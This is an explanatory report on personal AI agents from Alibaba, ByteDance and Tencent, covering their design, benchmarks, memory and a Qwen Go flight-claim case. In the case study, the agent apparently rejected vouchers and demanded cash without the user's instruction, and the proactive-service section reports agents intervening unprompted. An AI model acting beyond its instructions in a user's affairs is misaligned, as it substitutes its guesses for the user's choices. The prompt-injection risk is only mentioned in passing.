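# Personal AI assistant agents from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent

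## What a personal agent is, and why three Chinese companies are building one

A personal agent is an AI assistant that carries out everyday tasks for one person over time, using that person's accounts, data and preferences. The tasks are mostly errands, such as claiming a refund, booking a badminton court or ringing a restaurant. In the autumn of 2026, China's three largest consumer internet companies were all working on one. Invited testers were trying Alibaba's Qwen Go. ByteDance had opened a beta test of Xiaodou to people with an invitation code. Tencent was testing Xiaowei inside its messaging app, WeChat, and offering developers a trial of LightVela, an assistant that runs in the cloud.

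### Chatbot, office agent and personal agent

Suppose a traveller types "my flight was late". A chatbot, an AI program that answers messages but takes no action outside the conversation, can explain when a passenger may claim compensation and draft the complaint. The traveller still has to find the booking, work out whom to contact, send the complaint and follow up. An office agent, which companies sell for work tasks such as reports, spreadsheets and meetings, might turn the delay into an expense claim, or into a table of every late flight the sales team took that quarter. A personal agent would search the traveller's past orders for the flight, check the delay, contact the seller and pursue the claim until the seller paid or refused.

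Qwen Go has done something close to this for an invited tester who could not remember which flight had been late. The agent still obtained 70 yuan (about $10) in cash, the business daily 每日经济新闻 reported in *“千问Go！”即将发布，AI已能协商航班理赔、预约场馆* (2026). In *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, Ortutay (2026) of the Associated Press used email to make the same distinction. A chatbot helps with the wording, while an agent could "theoretically" read a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it.

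Office agents and personal agents are harder to tell apart, because they use much the same technology. ByteDance released an office agent, Doubao Work, on 25 August 2026. With the user's permission, it can operate a browser and a computer, fill in forms and compare material across programs, according to 卜 in *加入个人AI Agent大战！豆包被曝将推个人助理产品“Spell”，4月已内测*. It can also pass long jobs to a cloud computer, a machine in a data centre with its own browser, where an agent keeps working after the user closes the app. A personal agent needs all these abilities too, but it differs in whose affairs it handles and where the result goes. Office work usually ends in a document that the user can correct before anyone else sees it, while an errand ends in somebody else's system as an order, a cancellation or a payment in the user's name, where a mistake is harder to undo. A personal agent also needs memory,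 which is a store of facts about the user that it consults in later tasks, so that the user doesn't have to repeat details such as a seat preference.

Office agents are the more established business in China, and each of the three companies has one. The market research firm QuestMobile put the monthly users of all such products at 193 million in October 2026, up 84.4% from July. 界面新闻's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026) gives 46.7 million for Alibaba's Qwen Office, 36.7 million for Tencent's WorkBuddy and 19.3 million for Doubao Work. QuestMobile's figure for Qwen Office was only 7.9 million a month earlier, and the October count adds up several kinds of device, so part of the increase may come from the counting method.

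### What the three companies start from

Running an errand requires a shop, a payment system or a booking page, and the three companies already own many of the ones Chinese consumers use.

Alibaba runs the shopping site Taobao and the map service Amap, and its affiliate Ant runs the payment app Alipay. Alibaba's chatbot, Qwen, shares a name with the company's AI models. ByteDance owns the chatbot Doubao, the short-video app Douyin (the Chinese counterpart of TikTok) and Feishu, a workplace suite in which people keep documents, meeting notes and project plans. Tencent owns WeChat, which people use to send messages, make payments and run mini programs, which are small apps that open inside WeChat without separate installation.

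The older apps have far more users than the chatbots. In QuestMobile's ranking for the first half of 2026, WeChat had 1.154 billion monthly users, Douyin 1.029 billion, Taobao 983 million and Alipay 952 million, according to *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026) by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the portal iFeng. The most useful chatbot figures come from QuestMobile's third-quarter report of 20 October, which 杨 (2026) published on the news site DoNews in *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告*. They are shown here beside the first-half figures, with DeepSeek, an independent AI company, included for comparison.

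| Chatbot | Owner | Monthly users, first-half 2026 ranking | Monthly users, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | ByteDance | 382 million | 419 million |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 167 million | 158 million |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 130 million | 123 million |

A monthly user may have opened the app only once, and the products differ more in how often people use them. In September the average Doubao user opened it 72 times, or more than twice a day, compared with 65.9 times for DeepSeek, 38.7 for Tencent's own chatbot, Yuanbao, and fewer than 20 for Qwen, according to 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026). Qwen's 158 million monthly users are therefore less attached to it than their number suggests. None of these figures measures how often people ask the apps to carry out tasks for them, and a person who asks Doubao for a recipe every evening may never trust it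 to make a payment.

The chatbot ranking also leaves out other widely used AI products. QuestMobile counted 639 million monthly users of AI features inside existing apps, a category that includes Alipay's assistant functions and WeChat's Xiaowei, and 783 million users of phone makers' built-in assistants. Tencent's weak position in chatbots is therefore little indication of how well it could do with an agent that people reach through WeChat.

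The chatbots already have many users, but part of the case for building agents is that errands would give those users a reason to return that conversation alone may not. QuestMobile concluded in November that the fight over "entrances", the apps people open first, was nearly over, and that companies were now competing over how often people come back. It reached this conclusion even though users of stand-alone AI apps had grown 82.1% in a year. Doubao, the market leader, was still gaining users, but uses per person had fallen 6.1% since June and minutes per person had fallen 7.8%.

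Lock-in is the other attraction. *腾讯悄悄做了个“中国版Muse”* (2026), an essay on 人人都是产品经理, a site for product managers, argues that users can easily swap one AI model for another but would find it hard to leave an agent that has accumulated a year or two of their history, contacts and habits. The Chinese products are too new for anyone to have measured whether people stay.

### The foreign trigger: Muse, dots and Instinct

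On 8 September 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released a personal agent named Muse to adults in the United States. *Introducing Muse* (2026) promised an agent that "actually does the work". Earlier agents had been used mostly by programmers and office workers. The Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) described Muse as one of the first agents from a major technology company aimed at the mass market.

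Muse gives each user a dedicated virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud that holds both the agent and the user's data. According to Meta (2026), Muse can open a browser there, fill in forms and continue a task after the user closes the app. People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. It stores facts about them and makes unprompted suggestions, such as turning a saved recipe video into a shopping list.

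A separate program, Sentinel, sits between Muse and the internet. It allows each action Muse proposes, blocks it or refers it to the user, who has to approve sensitive steps such as sending an email or making a purchase. Meta did not want a permission request at every step. Its executives told Axios that people who face too many requests start approving them by reflex (*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). Muse is free for ordinary use, and heavier users can subscribe for $20 or $100 a month. It had no advertising at launch.

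The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Muse had more than 2.5 million downloads after two weeks and more than 3.4 million before the end of the third. The app reached the top of the American download charts. Meta's share price rose more than 20% in the two weeks after the launch, which added over $200 billion to the company's value. These figures show curiosity among users and investors, but they do not measure how many errands Muse completed.

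The best evidence on that question is less flattering. Paul (2026), in *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, reported for Reuters on 22 September that people had been making some of the agent's phone calls. Muse can call American businesses to book a haircut, check stock or ask for a quote, but businesses often hung up when they heard a machine. Meta then switched on a "human concierge" for half of its own employees, which let Muse hand a call to a contractor. According to internal posts that Reuters saw, some tests suggested that human callers could raise the success rate to 95–98%, compared with an unspecified "lower percentage" for the AI.

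Employees objected that private details could leak to call centres. One employee, who had asked Muse to negotiate an internet bill, found a racist remark by the contractor in the transcript. A Meta vice president conceded that the company should not have started without proper disclosure and said it had withdrawn the feature for the time being. The test covered only staff, so it does not show that contractors were placing calls for the general public. It does suggest that telephone errands depend heavily on the person who answers, and a better model may not persuade that person.

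OpenAI answered on 29 September with a product officially called dots (OpenAI, *Introducing dots*), though several reports in and about China call it "o". A single agent is a dot, and each has its own cloud computer. OpenAI began with subscribers to its Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, a much narrower audience than Meta's (Fried, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*). On 28 September, the San Francisco startup Instinct had raised $1 billion at a valuation of $10 billion. Its agent has no app, and people with an invitation reach it by text message, phone or email (龙, *“用户日增速10%”！成立仅1年，“当红个人AI代理”Instinct估值已达100亿美元*).

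### What came before Muse and what sped up after it

Muse was available only in the United States, so it took no customers from the Chinese companies. It gave them a worked-out design and a public demonstration of demand, though not the idea itself.

ByteDance's work is the clearest case. Its personal agent project, Spell, entered internal testing in April 2026, five months before Muse. The project is run by the team that builds the Doubao phone assistant, which operates a phone's apps for its owner. These details come from a Sina Tech report based on unnamed sources, cited in *ByteDance's Doubao reportedly preparing personal AI agent, codenamed Spell* (Wu, 2026). One source said ByteDance had brought its release forward because of the attention Muse and Instinct were getting abroad. The financial magazine Caixin similarly heard from inside the company that staff had been pushing the project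 hard before the National Day holiday in early October. The invitation-only beta of Xiaodou opened on 24 November, eleven weeks after Muse. The reviewer in 凤凰网科技's *能刷抖音、替人给商家打电话，字节小豆深度实测* (2026) found its layout very close to Muse's.

The evidence for Alibaba is thinner. The Qwen app could already shop, hail a ride and send a parcel in early 2026. In September, at Alibaba's annual cloud computing conference, Apsara, the Qwen team said it was speeding up work on a personal agent. By 13 October, invited testers were posting their results with Qwen Go. Five weeks is very little time to build an agent that haggles with customer service, so most of the work probably predates Muse, though Alibaba may have decided when to unveil the agent after Muse appeared. No source inside Alibaba has confirmed or denied this.

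Sources disagree about when Tencent released LightVela. The essay on the product managers' site places the release before Muse's but gives no date, and its author learned of the product from a social media post. Caixin dates the launch to late September, which is the safer date. The essay was published on 27 September and describes a working service, so LightVela was online by then at the latest. 凤凰网科技's *消息称字节、腾讯加速个人AI智能体研发，追赶Meta Muse* (2026) brought Caixin's account to a wider public. According to its headline, both ByteDance and Tencent are hurrying to catch up with Muse, but the article gives evidence of haste only for ByteDance. QuestMobile's third-quarter report lists Xiaowei among WeChat's functions, so it was in the app by October, but it is still unclear when the test began.

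The timeline below gives each product's status at the date shown.

| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Alibaba opens the Qwen app | Public beta of a chatbot |
| December 2025 | ByteDance shows the Doubao phone assistant on a prototype handset | Technical preview |
| Early 2026 | The Qwen app offers shopping, ride-hailing and parcel delivery | General release |
| April 2026 | ByteDance begins testing Spell | Internal test, reported by unnamed sources |
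| 25 August 2026 | ByteDance launches Doubao Work | General release of an office agent |
| 8 September 2026 | Meta launches Muse | General release, United States only |
| 16 September 2026 | The Doubao phone goes on sale | General release |
| 22 September 2026 | Reuters reveals that contractors placed some of Muse's calls | Internal test, since withdrawn |
| September 2026 | The Qwen team announces faster work on a personal agent | Statement of intent |
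| Late September 2026 | Tencent puts LightVela online | Developer trial |
| 28 September 2026 | Instinct raises $1 billion | Invitation-only beta |
| 29 September 2026 | OpenAI launches dots | Limited rollout to paying subscribers |
| 29 September 2026 | Sina Tech reports that ByteDance is hurrying Spell towards release | Reported by unnamed sources |
| 13 October 2026 | 每日经济新闻 reports that Qwen Go is about to launch | Test with invited users; launch reported by unnamed sources |
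| 20 October 2026 | QuestMobile lists Xiaowei among WeChat's AI functions | Test inside WeChat |
| 24 November 2026 | ByteDance opens Xiaodou | Invitation-only beta |
| 1 December 2026 | QuestMobile puts October's office agent users at 193 million | Market estimate |

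## How a personal agent carries out an errand

ByteDance illustrates its Doubao phone assistant with the request "Book me a car to the office." The assistant confirms a commonly used address, selects a type of vehicle and starts the order, as Ma reported in *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (2026). The request leaves out the pickup point, office address, departure time and maximum fare. A personal agent has to fill in these details, operate software that can book a car, and notice when something goes wrong.

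### The working loop

Agents of this kind repeat a cycle of reasoning, acting and observing. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed research team, counts one pass as a step. At each step the model receives the user's request, the latest view of the screen and a record of what it has done so far. It returns brief reasoning and an action, and the surrounding software carries out the action and sends back the new screen. No one scripts the actions in advance, so the same request can lead to different actions if the app shows a pop-up.

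In the first pass at booking the car, the model mostly reads. It has to work out that "the office" is a place whose address it should already have, and that "book" means placing an order, not just finding a price. Then it looks up information about the user. The office address may be in memory. A connector, which is a link the user has authorized to another product, may let the agent read the calendar and find that today's meeting is in a different building.

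If the agent can't find a detail it needs anywhere, it should ask the user. *MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes test tasks that an agent can't finish without asking, such as a request to email Kevin when the phone doesn't have his address. A second AI model plays the user and supplies the address when asked. At the end of 2025, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 62.2% of these tasks, and one built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed 24.4%.

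Once it has the details, the model drafts a plan: open the ride-hailing app, enter the destination, compare car types, stop before paying. Then it acts and looks at the result. In *MAPLE* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes down before each action what the next screen should show, such as an open menu. A separate module then compares that prediction with the actual screen, and the agent uses the comparison to revise its next move. General lessons, for example that three vertical dots open a settings menu, go into a "playbook" for later tasks.

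The agent should ask for confirmation before a step that is hard to undo. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's MAI-UI team, describes a separate action that the model uses to request missing information and to get explicit consent before making payments or handling sensitive data. The user can also take over the phone to log in or pay. When booking the car, a useful question would state the pickup point, destination, car type and fare, so that the user could quickly spot a wrong address.

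The last action ends the task with an answer and a status of success or failure. The model assigns that status itself and can be wrong. People aren't reliable judges either. In *AndroidDaily*, Sui, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed five non-experts 100 recordings of agents at work whose outcome was hard to see. Even with written criteria for success, each non-expert agreed with the expert verdict in only 56–67% of cases, mostly because they overlooked small details. The order page in the ride-hailing app is therefore better evidence of a booking than the agent's message about it.

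### Three ways to book the car

An agent can order directly through a service interface that the ride company provides for software. It can also use screen operation, reading the app's display and tapping as a person would, or open the company's website in a browser on a cloud computer.

| | Service interface | Screen operation | Browser on a cloud computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | Structured text, such as car types with fares | A picture of the phone's screen | A picture of a web page, plus text from any commands it runs |
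| What it sends | A named function with the pickup point, destination and car type | Taps at coordinates, swipes, typed text | Clicks, typed text, commands |
| What makes it fail | No function for the task, or a wrong value | A missed tap, a loop, an app that refuses agents | A login check, a blocked page, a broken-off chat |
| How the failure shows | An error message, or a valid order for the wrong trip | An unexpected screen, or no progress | A stalled page, or a request for the user to log in |
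| Time and computing | Few exchanges | A model call for nearly every screen | Many model calls, and a machine that stays on |

The Qwen app books rides through a service interface, using Alibaba's own services and its open platform for other companies. In *首发｜升级个人AI助理，千问将推出Personal Agent「千问Go！」*, 申 writes that such errands have a clear goal and few stages, which let the app finish them quickly. The agent can use only the functions a company chooses to expose. Kong and colleagues gave their test agents 15 functions from the map service Amap, including ones that turn an address into coordinates or plan a route. These functions cover most of the preparation for a ride but can't order it.

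*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison. It compares agents that tapped the screen with agents that typed commands to Android, the phone's operating system, on the same phone tasks. Using a command line is like using a ride company's interface in that the agent exchanges text and never looks at the screen, though the two interfaces are different. Deleting one video took seven steps by screen and three by command. But the two approaches performed about equally over the 116 everyday tasks of AndroidWorld, a standard test. The best command agent succeeded on 71.8% of tasks in an average of 15.2 steps, and the best screen agent that the team could rerun succeeded on 69.3% in an average of 15.5.

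Command agents did much better than screen agents on 45 further tasks that the team designed to suit commands, such as finding the three largest expense categories or checking who had texted during yesterday's meetings. They completed 60.7–68.9% of these tasks, against 22.2–33.3% for screen agents. Direct access seems to help most when an errand involves many records or several apps, which a single car booking usually doesn't.

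Both kinds of agent often disobeyed some part of the instruction, but their other failures differed. Screen agents tended to repeat steps or stop too early, while command agents took actions that didn't match their own reasoning or checked the result poorly. Poor checking is a particular danger with a service interface, because an order sent to the wrong address still returns a booking number.

Running a command agent through the 116 tasks once cost about $2 to $64 in model use, or roughly 1.5 to 55 cents a task, depending mainly on the model.

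**Screen operation.** The model receives a screenshot and returns an action, such as a tap at a pair of coordinates. This method needs no interface from the ride company, although an app can still block agents. ByteDance still offered screen operation as a beta function when it launched the consumer version of its phone assistant in September 2026. Qwen-UI-Agent has eight screen actions: click, double-click, long press, type, open an app, drag, press a system button and wait. It can also run a command, call a service interface, ask the user or end the task.

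Sui and colleagues measured how long agents take per step on real phones, using 350 tasks in 94 commercial apps, including ride-hailing apps. ByteDance's Seed1.8 model took 7.9 seconds per step, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash took 14.7. At those speeds, a ten-step booking would take about 80 seconds with Seed1.8 and about two and a half minutes with Gemini 3 Flash.

The delay also causes errors. A pop-up or late-loading item can move a button down the screen after the model has chosen it from a screenshot, so the tap lands on something else. In a ride-hailing app that could be a more expensive car. The agent then has to go back from an unexpected page, which takes more steps. Other agents lost track of what they had done and cycled between the same few screens until their allowance ran out. One, told to select a pizza, tapped scrambled eggs with tomato. The same model, asked about the picture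 outside the agent set-up, had correctly found no pizza in it.

Faster models are one remedy, though they are somewhat less accurate. ByteDance stored UI-TARS-2's internal numbers at lower precision and cut the time per round from 4.0 to 2.5 seconds. The model's success rate on OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks, fell from 47.5% to 44.4%.

**Cloud computer.** The agent opens the ride company's website in the cloud computer's browser. The cloud computer doesn't have the user's location and may not be logged in to the user's account, so this is an awkward way to get a car in the next five minutes. It suits errands with a lot of waiting, such as the flight-delay claim that Qwen Go pursued. When the agent's phone call failed, it went back to the order page and looked for a human to chat with. 申 lists login checks, interrupted customer-service chats and failed operations among the obstacles, and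 argues that the completion rate depends on the agent's ability to try another method when one fails.

An errand takes a lot of computing because the agent calls the model repeatedly, page after page, while the cloud machine stays on. In October 2026 Citigroup forecast that the world market for central processors would grow from $29 billion in 2025 to $300 billion in 2030, partly because of the load from personal agents. Commands can shorten the work. Giving UI-TARS-2 a terminal and other tools as well as the screen raised its score on BrowseComp-zh, a test of difficult web research in Chinese, from 32.1% to 50.5%. Qwen-UI-Agent also saves steps by sending several actions at once, which it does in more than 40% of its outputs on computer tasks.

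### Training a model to use a phone

Alibaba's early Mobile-Agent systems, from 2024, used a general-purpose model in a pipeline that planned, acted and reflected. Its later GUI-Owl models, like ByteDance's UI-TARS series, learn to go from screenshot to action within one model. Examples to learn from are hard to find because the web, though full of text, has few recordings of people using apps. ByteDance found especially few for Chinese-language software. Most recordings also showed what people did but not why.

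ByteDance installed recording software on annotators' own computers and had them think aloud as they worked. Experts demonstrated complex tasks, and novices struggled through unfamiliar ones, which gave the model examples of trial and error. In a second stage, the model attempted tasks live while a person accepted each proposed action or replaced it with a better one.

The third stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks repeatedly and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. A program can judge success in a game. For open-ended web tasks, ByteDance used UI-TARS-2 itself as the judge, working from the text history and the last five screenshots. It passed a fairly high share of failures, yet training on its judgments still worked. The team explains that a failed attempt also contains many correct steps. Reinforcement learning concentrated on browser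 tasks, but it also raised the AndroidWorld score from 64.6% to 73.3%.

In 2026, Alibaba moved part of the training onto real phones. Simulated apps lack many of the permission requests, interruptions and changing layouts of real ones, and a model that does well in simulation often fails outside it. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes more than 100 physical devices running over 150 apps. Training also used about 10,000 simulated environments at once, and a single attempt at a task could exceed 100 steps. The training system favoured tasks the model sometimes completed, and replaced tasks the model had mastered with harder ones.

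### What the benchmarks measure

The AndroidWorld benchmark tests agents on a simulated phone with 20 apps, and a script checks the phone's state afterwards to see whether the task is done. By late 2025 the best agents were scoring above 90%, which made them hard to tell apart. Kong and colleagues built MobileWorld as a harder successor, with 201 tasks. Its tasks take 27.8 steps on average, compared with 14.3 in AndroidWorld, and 62.2% of them involve more than one app, compared with 9.5%. The team used open-source substitutes for commercial apps so that they could check results exactly by reading the apps' databases.

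Researchers can't access the databases of commercial apps, so for AndroidDaily, Sui and colleagues wrote criteria for each task and had an AI judge check the screenshots against them. The judge agreed with human reviewers 87.37% of the time.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Success rates |
|---|---|---|
| MobileWorld, screen-only part | 117, in substitute apps | Qwen-UI-Agent 82.1%, ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro 73.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 70.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 67.5% |
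| MobileWorld-Real | More than 400, in over 100 apps on real phones | Qwen-UI-Agent 92.2%, Seed 2.1 Pro 88.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 85.4%, Claude Opus 4.8 84.7% |
| AndroidDaily, first version | 235, on real phones | Qwen-UI-Agent 97.5% |
| AndroidDaily, May 2026 version | 350, in 94 apps on real phones | Gemini 3 Flash 62.0%, Seed2.0 Pro 45.4%, UI-TARS-1.5 42.3% |

In December 2025 the best single model on MobileWorld's screen-only tasks was ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS, at 26.3%. Seven months later Qwen-UI-Agent reached 82.1%. Wang and colleagues showed that an agent can also improve without retraining. MAPLE, using its playbook and an unmodified Gemini 3 Flash, completed 60.25% of the 161 MobileWorld tasks it attempted, which included those that required asking the user a question.

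The two AndroidDaily rows appear to conflict because they come from different tests with the same name. According to the results in *Trace2World* (2026), Qwen-UI-Agent scored 97.5% on the 235-task version. The 350-task version was also used on an older generation of models. Alibaba's model has led on MobileWorld and MobileWorld-Real, both of which Alibaba built.

An agent's score depends heavily on the test. MAI-UI-8B, a small forerunner of Qwen-UI-Agent, scored 68.1% on AndroidWorld and 26.3% on MobileWorld when Gu and colleagues reran it. It scored 9.7% on the 350 tasks in commercial apps. Every model that Sui and colleagues tested also scored lower on more complicated requests, as when a user asks for the cheapest car that seats five and arrives before nine instead of just any car. Gemini 3 Flash scored 69.4% on tasks with at most two conditions and 58.0% on those with three or more.

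### Memory

An agent needs one kind of memory during an errand and another between errands. During an errand, UI-TARS-2 keeps the most recent steps in full and summarizes older ones, because a long run of screenshots would be more than the model can process. Between errands, an agent relies on stored facts about the user, or on a log of past actions from which it can infer those facts.

Two common ways to bring those facts back are to give the model the whole history, or to search the history for passages close in meaning to the request and supply only those. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a simulated phone and found that neither was better for every model. Search raised the success rate of one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 13.6% to 20.4% when the log held only relevant entries, but lowered that of another, UI-Venus-1.5-8B, from 15.6% to 13.7%.

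Agents also had less trouble knowing the facts than knowing what to ask. The strongest model in the study, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 94.4% of the easier tasks with explicit instructions. It completed 44.2% of requests such as "order lunch for me", where the right answer depended on the person. Two-thirds of those failures happened because it asked too little before acting. In another 27.1%, it satisfied some of the user's preferences but missed others, as when an agent remembers the usual car type but forgets the spending limit. Only 4.2% came from trouble operating the phone.

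Memories also go out of date. A user who changes jobs still has hundreds of rides to the old office on record, and an agent that counts past trips will keep choosing that address. *STALE* (2026) collects 400 test cases in which an outdated fact about a user can still influence an agent. It proposes explicitly judging whether a fact still holds, archiving it if not, and limiting what reaches the model. An agent can also update too eagerly, for example by replacing the office address after one visit to a client's building. Old files in a connected document store can mislead an agent just as outdated memories can.

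### Proactive service

Proactive service means the agent raises or starts a task the user did not ask for at that moment. The simplest mechanism is a schedule. The agent runs a check at a set time and sends a message. 人人都是产品经理 gives two examples that Tencent's LightVela can produce, a news digest every morning and a project summary every Friday.

The other mechanism is a trigger. Alibaba's team connected Qwen-UI-Agent to a phone's notifications. In the team's demonstration, the agent receives notice of a cancelled flight, identifies the trip and searches for other flights through a service interface. It asks for approval, rebooks by operating the phone's screen, and then moves the affected meeting on a computer. Reading notifications also exposes an agent to prompt injection, in which it mistakes text for an instruction from its user.

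Deciding whether to interrupt is harder than either mechanism. Suppose a user takes a car to the office at 8:30 on most weekdays. At 8:15 the agent could order one, offer to order one, or stay silent, but on a public holiday it should stay silent. Chen and colleagues tested this choice with 64 tasks, each run for four invented users whose different routines called for different responses to the same situation. Of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures, 60% were interventions that the user's routine did not justify, 20% were missed occasions to act, and only 5% involved carrying on after the user had said no.

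A cautious model makes fewer unwanted interventions but misses more cases where it should act. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B correctly stayed silent in 73.7% of the cases that called for silence, but acted in only 31.8% of those that called for action. Timing also matters, because an offer to book the car is worth little once the user is late. *HALO* (2026) points to recent research that models the window in which an action is still useful.

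### The arithmetic of long errands

Small error rates compound over a long task. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any failed step ruins the errand, all n steps succeed with probability p to the power n. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete a 20-step errand about 67% of the time, and at 99% per step it would complete about 82%. For 28 steps, roughly the MobileWorld average, the figures are 57% and 75%. Under the same assumptions, Qwen-UI-Agent's 82.1% on that benchmark would correspond to about 99.3% per step.

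The formula usually gives too low a chance of success, because an agent that checks the result of each step can often repair a mistake. If it notices and undoes a share d of its errors and then retries the step once, the chance of completing a step rises from p to p + (1 − p) × d × p. With p at 98% and d at 80%, the chance per step rises to about 99.6%, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 67% to about 92%.

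Errors also tend to fall on the same errands, which lets more errands succeed. If half of all errands use a familiar app in which every step works, and the other half use an awkward app in which each step works 96% of the time, the average success rate per step is still 98%. But about 72% of 20-step errands succeed, compared with about 67% if every step had a 98% chance of working.

UI-TARS-2 completed more desktop tasks when ByteDance allowed it more steps, so some of the attempts that failed under a lower limit could still have succeeded. Sui and colleagues found that the leading general-purpose models recovered from pop-ups and wrong pages by backtracking or planning again. Models trained specially to operate screens more often continued down the wrong path or repeated the same actions, and retrying doesn't help an agent that makes the same mistake every time.

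Recovery takes time as well. Gemini 3 Pro took 30 seconds a step in the same tests and often reached the 40-minute limit on long tasks, which helps explain why it scored below the faster Gemini 3 Flash. An agent also can't repair an error it doesn't detect. Even AndroidDaily's AI judge, built solely to find failures, passed 86 of 666 failed attempts as successes.

Some steps also can't be retried without consequences. An agent can easily correct a mistyped destination until it places the order, but after that a driver is on the way. It is therefore best for the agent to check the details and ask the user just before ordering, when every earlier mistake is still easy to fix.

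## Alibaba's Qwen Go: claims, refunds and bookings

Alibaba opened the Qwen app to the public in November 2025 and promoted it from the start as an assistant that gets things done. On 15 January 2026 the company connected it to Taobao, Alipay, Amap, the travel site Fliggy and Taobao's rapid-delivery service. The upgrade added more than 400 functions, according to a columnist's analysis, 新立场NewPosition's *千问Go* (2026). Users could order takeaways and book flights or hotels by describing what they wanted, and could have the AI phone a restaurant to reserve a table.

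Wu Jia, who runs Qwen's consumer business, argued at the time that few AI apps would survive as separate entry points and that an all-round agent would have the advantage. Alibaba therefore kept adding errands to a single app. Most of the early errands followed a fixed sequence of steps through service interfaces.

### Scheduled tasks and the open platform

In August 2026 the app gained scheduled tasks, which repeat jobs such as compiling industry news or sorting email. TechNode's *Alibaba Adds Scheduled Tasks and Office Assistant to Qwen App* (2026) also lists an office assistant that reads notes, calendars and email and operates a browser, and a way to start a task on a phone and run it on a PC. *编辑部来了 AI 实习生* (Moonshot, 2026) describes how an editor used Qwen in a newsroom for 20 days. On 20 August, one of the editor's scheduled tasks caught a software update that the developer had released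 without a press notice.

The open platform followed on 10 August. It lets other companies build agents, each with a separate conversation inside the Qwen app. Users open one by typing @ and the name of the service, or by tapping a badge in the corner of the page. The first partners came from more than ten sectors and included the courier SF Express, the home-rental company Ziroom and the appliance maker Midea, according to China Economic Review's *Alibaba opens Qwen to AI agent developers* (2026), which cited Caixin. Alibaba's delivery company, Cainiao, and its Quark file service also joined.

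SF Express's agent can remember whom a customer sends parcels to, so "send a document to my client in Shanghai" is enough to arrange a pickup. With permission, an agent from the fund adviser Yingmi can read a customer's holdings and point out funds that duplicate each other. Alibaba supplies the shared parts, such as user accounts, payment and order records, according to the news service 紫牛新闻. It also suggested that a rental company could build a "rental calendar" for its tenants, covering cleaning, repairs, renewal and moving out. This was an idea for future partners, and the rental company Ziroom had not launched one.

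The platform lets an agent handle more kinds of errands, but only those involving something a company wants to sell through it. An airline or booking site has little commercial reason to build a function for claiming compensation. For errands like this, an agent has to use the same pages and customer-service channels as a person.

### What Qwen said at Apsara

At Alibaba's Apsara Conference, which opened on 22 September 2026, Qwen announced that it would use the agent abilities of its Qwen 3.8 models to build a new form of personal agent, so that everyone could have their own AI assistant. This wording follows the paraphrase in 紫牛新闻's *个人专属AI助理「千问Go！」来了* (2026). Press accounts credit the statement to Qwen without naming a speaker.

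*实测从一问一答到自主代办，个人智能体开启AI新竞争周期* (程, 2026) reports that Qwen spoke of continuous, personalized service for 300 million users, more than 20 service areas and over 1,000 companies that had applied to join the open platform. According to 新立场NewPosition, QuestMobile counted 166 million monthly users of the Qwen app in March, and its later counts did not exceed roughly that number, so the 300 million probably covers a longer period or several products. The companies' applications don't mean that users could reach their services.

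Alibaba's English press release that day was mostly about chips, cloud computing and models (Alibaba, 2026). It quotes the chairman, Joe Tsai, and the chief executive, Eddie Wu, on the growth of AI in general. Its main phone announcement was Qwen Intelligence, an agent platform for handset makers. Alibaba named the consumer assistant Qwen Go three weeks later.

### The delayed flight

The best-documented errand is the flight-delay claim. The user had booked a return trip between Lanzhou and Hangzhou and remembered that the outbound flight had been late, but not which flight it was. The user asked Qwen Go to seek compensation from customer service in the app. The request did not specify the flight number, date or airline, or the amount or form of compensation the user would accept.

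申 gives the fullest account of what happened next. Qwen Go opened the booking platform in the cloud and, once logged in, searched the past orders. The order pages didn't show which flights had been late, so the agent went through four orders, each with a different airline, and settled on China Eastern flight MU2445 using information from customer service.

Qwen Go then tried calling, but it ran into an error and an automated voice system and never reached a person who could deal with the claim. The sources differ on whether it called the airline (申) or the booking platform's customer service (每日经济新闻). It then went back to the order page, found a way to reach a human agent by text and presented the case there.

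Customer service offered flight vouchers worth 70 yuan in total. Qwen Go replied that it "explicitly" refused vouchers and would accept only cash. After several more exchanges, customer service agreed to pay the same amount in cash, which went directly to the user's Alipay account.

It isn't clear whether the user or the agent decided to insist on cash. In 申's version, the user rejected the vouchers and the agent relayed the refusal in the chat. 每日经济新闻 and 紫牛新闻 report that the agent pressed for cash as soon as it saw the offer, without mentioning the user. If the agent refused on its own, it was guessing what the user wanted rather than following an instruction, and a frequent flyer might have been happy with a voucher.

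Qwen Go had to make a choice at four points in the errand, and each could have gone differently.

| Point in the errand | What Qwen Go did | What could have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the flight | Picked one of four orders | A claim for a flight that was on time |
| The failed call | Switched to text | Repeated calls, or giving up |
| The voucher offer | Held out for cash | Losing the offer, or refusing something the user wanted |
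| The cash offer | Settled at 70 yuan | Accepting less than the user was entitled to |

The last row is the hardest to judge. The reports don't explain how customer service arrived at 70 yuan, so it's unclear whether a persistent human would have got more. 新立场NewPosition points out that a late flight only makes a claim possible. Whether the passenger is owed anything depends on the order, the airline's policy and any insurance.

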